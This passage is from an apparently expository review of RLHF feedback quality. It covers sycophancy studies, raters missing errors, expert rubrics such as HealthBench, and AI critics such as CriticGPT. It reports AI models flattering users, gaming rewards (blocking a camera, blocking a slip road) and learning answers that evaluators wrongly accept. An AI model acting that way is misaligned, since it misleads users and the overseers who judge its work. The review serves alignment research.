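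The experiments are harder to interpret because they compare support with condemnation. According to the preprint, the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Some participants had probably behaved quite well and were right to give it a low rating. The chatbot may also have made people more apologetic than they should have been, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot to compare with, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. This objection applies less to the experiments based on Reddit disputes, where the disapproving reply at least matched other people's judgement.

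The researchers also measured what people intended to do immediately afterwards, not what they did. Each participant scored only one of the two kinds of reply, so nobody chose between them. A rater who saw both together might notice that one never mentioned how the other person felt, since the supportive chatbot considered the other person's perspective less often.

Even so, the results weaken the argument that the listener's verdict is enough to decide whether a reply was good. A user can say immediately whether a reply was comforting, but it may take weeks to find out whether it was good advice. RLHF usually collects the verdict right after the reply, so a reward model learns much more about whether replies comfort users than about how the advice turns out.

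### Better instructions, more time and fresh labels

Telling raters what to look for helps with some tasks, as coaching did for summaries, but it has been less effective against the errors described here. Chi and colleagues gave lay raters a checklist that named each form of endorsement, and the raters still missed 12 of the 30 cases. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly whether each text contained factual errors, and the text's tone still affected their answers. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only honest and helpful replies, yet Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user predicted those crowdworkers' choices.

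None of these studies compared raters who had the instructions with similar raters who didn't, so there may have been even more errors without the instructions. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of knowledgeable raters could reduce these errors, but they didn't test this. Sharma and colleagues gave an instruction to the reward model instead of the raters. When they added a request for truthful replies to the start of each conversation it scored, the reward model consistently selected less sycophantic replies. An instruction can evidently help a judge that has the relevant knowledge but gives it too little weight. It can't supply knowledge that a rater lacks, which is one reason developers also use rubrics and AI critiques.

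More time helps when raters can check an answer. In Wen and colleagues' study, groups of three to five people produced the answer key for the reading questions without a time limit, so careful readers can evidently get these questions right. But giving more time to the raters who supply the training data may not be enough. One of the two reward models for that task was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena visitors, who often spend only about a minute on each vote. After training with either reward model, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points. The two sets of judgements also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of time.

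The programming task also gives little reason to think that a little extra time would help much. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on those from the original. They wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model's programs, but made more mistakes on them. A much longer limit might have helped, since the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, exposed the faults. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, so extra time would only have let them think longer about what they already knew.

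Collecting new labels while the policy trains corrects a different kind of error, in which the reward model misjudges outputs that no rater has seen. Leike and colleagues point out that continued feedback lets a person spot and correct unwanted behaviour as it appears. New comparisons can fix the reward model if raters recognise that the behaviour is bad, as anyone watching the policy's endless rallies in Pong probably would.

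New comparisons reinforce a mistake when the raters make it too. More clips of the robot hand from the same angle, without the white lines, would have trained the reward model to score blocking the camera as a good grasp. Wen and colleagues collected no new labels during training, but the people who judged the finished model's outputs accepted 65 to 70 per cent of its wrong answers to the reading questions. Training on those judgements would have rewarded most of the mistakes again. In OpenAI's test, a small group of users also gave new judgements of the latest model, and the results favoured releasing it.

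## When to use experts, written criteria or AI help instead

When most raters miss the same fault, a developer has to bring in knowledge that the raters lack. The developer can hire specialists to rate outputs, or to write criteria that a language model can use to check thousands of outputs. AI systems can also point out possible flaws for a lay rater to confirm.

### Paying for specialist raters

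*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons of chatbot replies, a little over half of them from specialists. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge replies in languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. They could search the web to check facts but couldn't use language models.

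Reward models trained on these comparisons scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. Expertise may explain only part of the gain, because the dataset was also more than four times as large as its predecessor and covered more subjects.

The researchers calculated the raters' agreement, a kappa of 0.89 weighted to count large disagreements more, after keeping only the three verdicts on each pair that agreed most and dropping the pair if even those three differed widely. If four engineers slightly preferred the tidier of two programs, and a fifth strongly preferred the other after finding a security hole in the tidier one, this filter would discard the fifth engineer's verdict. The raters of general requests, who faced a lower bar for entry, also agreed with one another as closely as the engineers did, so the high kappa is weak evidence of expertise.

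Specialist data is expensive, and developers have to book work on mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks. This money goes to a vendor that recruits and manages the raters, so the contract price doesn't translate directly into an hourly wage. Lambert also expects developers to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, put the cost of 5,500 Atari comparisons at $36.

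Specialists can notice things that simpler tests don't measure. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on simulated therapy sessions. The chatbots generally did worse than the original model on a multiple-choice counselling exam, but psychotherapists judged them significantly better at playing the therapist. Only two therapists gave scores, and the study had no lay raters, who might have noticed the same improvement.

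### When the experts disagree

Experts don't always give a developer a clear standard. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to rate 712 chatbot replies as fatally flawed, poor or good, according to how human the conversation felt. All three agreed on only 364 replies, or 51 per cent. Three people choosing at random would agree on 11 per cent.

The experts differed over style, what the user was feeling and whether to offer advice. One person may find a brief reply cold, while another finds it tactful. Lin and colleagues argue that neither is wrong, so more training wouldn't and shouldn't remove the disagreement. If they are right, a developer who replaces lay raters with experts on such questions gains little and loses a larger, more varied sample of opinion.

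Experts can also all make the same mistake. In one conversation, a chatbot gave the user a diagnosis and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. All three experts rated the reply as passing or good, but an AI judge with written criteria flagged the problem. The experts were judging how natural the conversation was, and presumably none of them read it as a doctor would.

Doctors disagree about medical answers too. HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations and criteria for judging the replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors decided whether a reply met a criterion. The doctors split in 22.5 per cent of cases. They said "met" 77 per cent of the time, and two doctors answering at random at that rate would have split in about 35 per cent of cases. Their kappa,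 which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore a little under 0.4.

The physician's identity explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually strict doctors didn't cause the disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians more information about the patient might therefore help more than hiring different physicians, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

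### Criteria in plain language

Physicians can also write the grading criteria before the chatbot answers. For each HealthBench conversation, they wrote a rubric, a list of criteria each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model then decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive points and limited to the range from 0 to 1.

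In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their company's medical assistant. In one example, a clinician asks what to do about a haemophilia patient who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling.

| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
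| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the reply scores 0. A lay rater might have liked this reply, which discussed fluids, clotting factor and monitoring, without noticing that it left out the call for help.

Writing the criteria takes expert time, but applying them takes little effort. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions against 41,180 criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. That is a modest standard, because kappa among the physicians is below 0.4.

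Rubrics can also replace the reward model in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model read a reference answer to each question and wrote 7 to 20 criteria from it. The policy then wrote 16 replies to the question, a second model graded them, and reinforcement learning made the better replies more likely. One version calculated the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

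Here c is 1 if the reply meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, such as 1.0 for an essential point and 0.3 for an optional one. Another version worked better overall. Its grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score, so nobody had to tune the weights. The table shows how policies trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
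|---|---|
| Only the question and the reply | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the human-written ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Someone still had to supply the medical knowledge in that answer.

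HealthBench grades replies with rubrics, so training on rubrics also prepares a model for that test. However, a related experiment found gains of up to 7 per cent on multiple-choice science questions, which aren't graded with rubrics. None of the policies in the table learned from a reward model fitted to human comparisons, so the results don't show that rubrics work better than lay raters.

### What the criteria leave out

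A rubric can cover only the errors that its writer thought of. In an example from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), a reply that recommends a hundred times the safe dose gets almost the same score as the correct reply, because no criterion mentions the dose. The researchers planted a single medical error in each of many chatbot replies, without looking at the rubric, then graded the versions with and without the error. The score often stayed the same. When 12 clinical reviewers checked a sample of the planted errors, they judged about 80 per cent serious enough to change the diagnosis or treatment.

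Rubrics worked best when they named specific facts to check. In another experiment, Farrow and colleagues used very detailed rubrics to grade pairs of answers, one correct and one false. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer won 79 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half a win. Without the criteria about specific facts, the win rate fell to 66 per cent and the share of ties rose from 4 to 39 per cent.

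Adding criteria for known errors helped, but someone had to know about those errors beforehand. Checking each reply against medical sources also caught some errors the rubrics had missed. Both methods also produced objections to the unaltered replies, so a person still has to decide which objections are right.

In training, the policy isn't penalised for errors the rubric doesn't cover. The gushing customer-service reply exploited a similar gap in its formula. Farrow and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising for rubric scores made replies more complete but less factual.

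A high rubric score can also come from a good guess. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5 more and more of each of a series of difficult medical cases. On all four cases from one set, it earned at least 80 per cent of the points after roughly the first 40 words. The researchers suspect that such rubrics may reward lucky guesses instead of clinical reasoning.

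### Whether rubrics refute premise 1

Experts struggle to write reward functions (premise 1), yet a rubric is a reward function that experts have written. Like the lunar lander's reward, it is a weighted sum. But the lander's features all came from measurements, while a rubric can include a criterion such as "expresses appropriate uncertainty". A reward designer in 2017 had no program that could check such a criterion, but a language model can, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing and usually from human judgements too. By interpreting the criterion, the model takes on much of the difficulty that used to fall to the person writing the rule.

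Capable models can give different scores from the same rubric, which suggests that the rubric doesn't contain everything a grader needs. Buckley and colleagues gave three leading models the same rubric and the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' scores 68 per cent of the time, about as often as physicians matched each other (67 per cent), but GPT-5 did so only 30 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 28 per cent. No model was consistently the harshest, so a developer couldn't correct the differences by adding a few points to one model's scores.

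The researchers then trained a smaller model on 93 physician-scored answers from two cases. Its agreement with physicians on the diagnostic cases rose from 46 to 61 per cent. Putting scored examples in the instructions didn't reliably help. The physicians' scores evidently contained information about how to apply the rubric that the rubric lacked.

Farrow and colleagues found that more detailed criteria reduce the dependence on the grader, but then each question needs its own list. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a single list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, and it worked less well than rubrics written for each question. Physicians can say what a good answer to one question contains, but they haven't written a rule for good medical answers in general. For many questions, it is no longer true that experts can't write a useful reward at all, which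 is the strongest version of premise 1. A weaker version still holds, because written criteria work only with a grader that has learned how people judge.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, does the same with general principles. Developers give a model a principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply, and the model picks the better of two replies. They then fit a reward model to these choices and use it to train the policy as usual. In the original work, the model made the comparisons for harmlessness, but people still made those for helpfulness. A short list of principles is easy to read and change, but it leaves more to the model's interpretation than a rubric for one question does.

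AI agents may also be able to infer criteria from judgements that people can't explain. Lin and colleagues gave agents 200 replies on which their experts had been unanimous. The agents proposed criteria, graded the replies, looked for why they disagreed with the experts when they did, and revised the criteria. One of the resulting rules was to judge a reply's length by what the user asked for, not by what is relevant to the topic. The experts had preferred a one-sentence answer for someone in the middle of cooking, but none had stated this rule.

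On new conversations, a model using these criteria picked the experts' preferred reply 87 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a model with no criteria. The test used only replies on which the experts were unanimous, so it left out the hardest half. Even so, the rule was derived from unexplained judgements, which supports premise 2 and suggests that raters can be useful even when developers ultimately want a written rule.

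### Correcting a handwritten reward

Comparisons can also repair a formula instead of replacing it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a handwritten reward and learn a correction:

corrected reward = handwritten reward + correction

Suppose a designer wants traffic to flow smoothly and rewards average speed. The cars may learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join the motorway and slow them down. If a run with the slip road blocked earns 60 points and a run with it open earns 55, the reward favours the blocked run, but a rater prefers the open one. If a correction to the reward takes 7 points from the blocked run, it earns 53, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the open run an 88 per cent chance of being preferred.

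The method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of an older or simpler policy, updates the correction to the handwritten reward, and repeats. It discourages changes where the handwritten reward already matches the rater's preference. Where the two differ, it tends to lower the reward for the bad run rather than raise it for the good one, because handwritten rewards usually go wrong by giving too much reward to something harmful.

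In simulated tasks with known faults in the reward, repairing the reward took substantially fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so the experiments show how efficient the method is with good judgements. They did not test whether lay raters would provide such judgements. A lay rater could probably spot a blocked slip road, but might miss a fault in a reward for drug doses.

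### AI systems that point out flaws

An AI critic might help when a rater would struggle to find flaws alone, because a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a critic that identifies the faulty line in a large program and an input that makes the program fail. The critic does more of the searching, but the rater still decides whether the program does what the user wanted.

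To test whether AI help works, Leike recommends planting a subtle flaw in an answer and randomly assigning evaluators to look for it with or without help. In an experiment on summaries, people found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model. This was true of summaries written by AI, those written by people, and those in which people had planted flaws. Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle.

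OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases when the code contained naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones.

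A critic helps least when the rater can't check the criticism. A programmer can run the input that supposedly causes a crash, but a lay rater who reads that two drugs interact has to look it up or trust the critic. Leike calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem. A critic trained on the same raters' judgments as the policy may also miss the same faults.

### Whose preferences the raters represent

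Specialists may know better than users whether an answer is right, but their preferences can't represent those of users. Lay raters' preferences can, if the raters resemble the users. Suppose 80 per cent of younger people and 25 per cent of older people prefer a joking reply to a plain one. If 80 per cent of the raters are young, 69 per cent of the panel will prefer the joke (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 25). If only 30 per cent of users are young, about 42 per cent of users will prefer it.

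In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries during 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They also recorded the participants' backgrounds and what they said they wanted from a chatbot, so other researchers could see whose preferences each rating represented. They conclude that developers need to consider carefully who gives the feedback.

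Recruiting raters from many countries isn't enough to make them representative of those countries. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference, but vendors recruited them for their skills, not as a sample of any population. The mix of languages matched that of an existing collection of chatbot requests. This may suit a chatbot with similar users, but it doesn't make the Korean raters representative of Koreans.

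Even a representative panel can only choose between the replies it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied significantly more than the replies of 21 language models. If both replies reflect the same values, a rater who holds different ones can't show it by choosing. The paper therefore recommends generating deliberately different replies for people to compare.

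A single reward model also tends to favour the majority's preferences. If 60 per cent of users prefer formal replies and the reward model has no information about the user, training will push the policy towards formal replies for everyone. To serve the other 40 per cent, a developer has to give the reward model that information or let users choose a style.

### A choice for three tasks

If two versions of an airline's reply to a passenger with a missing suitcase give the same facts, for example, only the tone is left to judge, and comparisons by lay people are the natural choice. The airline should draw its raters from its passengers, show them replies that differ in tone, and expect them to disagree. Experts would cost more and might disagree just as much. According to Lambert, it is an open question whether the person who wrote a request should also judge the replies, since someone else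 may be less susceptible to flattery. Trained raters should still check a small sample for endorsement, which the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often missed.

For replies about how much of a painkiller to take, physicians should write criteria for each common question, naming the correct doses and the patients who must not take the drug. A model can apply these criteria once the developer has tested it on answers that physicians have scored. A separate check against medical sources can find errors the criteria don't cover, and physicians should examine the doubtful cases. Patients can judge which reply is easier to understand.

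The developer shouldn't simply add the patients' scores to the physicians'. Suppose one reply gets 9 for clarity and 0 for a dangerous dose, while another gets 6 for clarity and 2 for the correct dose. The dangerous reply wins by 9 to 8. Lin and colleagues avoid this in their scoring by giving any reply with a fatal flaw a 0, so clarity counts only among safe replies.

Comparisons by lay raters are nearly useless for testing whether a long mathematical proof is correct. If each of a proof's 200 steps has an independent 99.5 per cent chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. Both proofs in a comparison can easily be wrong, and raters would still pick one. Checking only the final result isn't enough either, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that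 penalise false steps even when the final answer is correct.

If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, and a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Otherwise, an AI critic can flag suspicious steps, and a mathematician who knows the field can check both those steps and the ones the critic didn't flag. Once two proofs are known to be correct, students can judge which is easier to follow.
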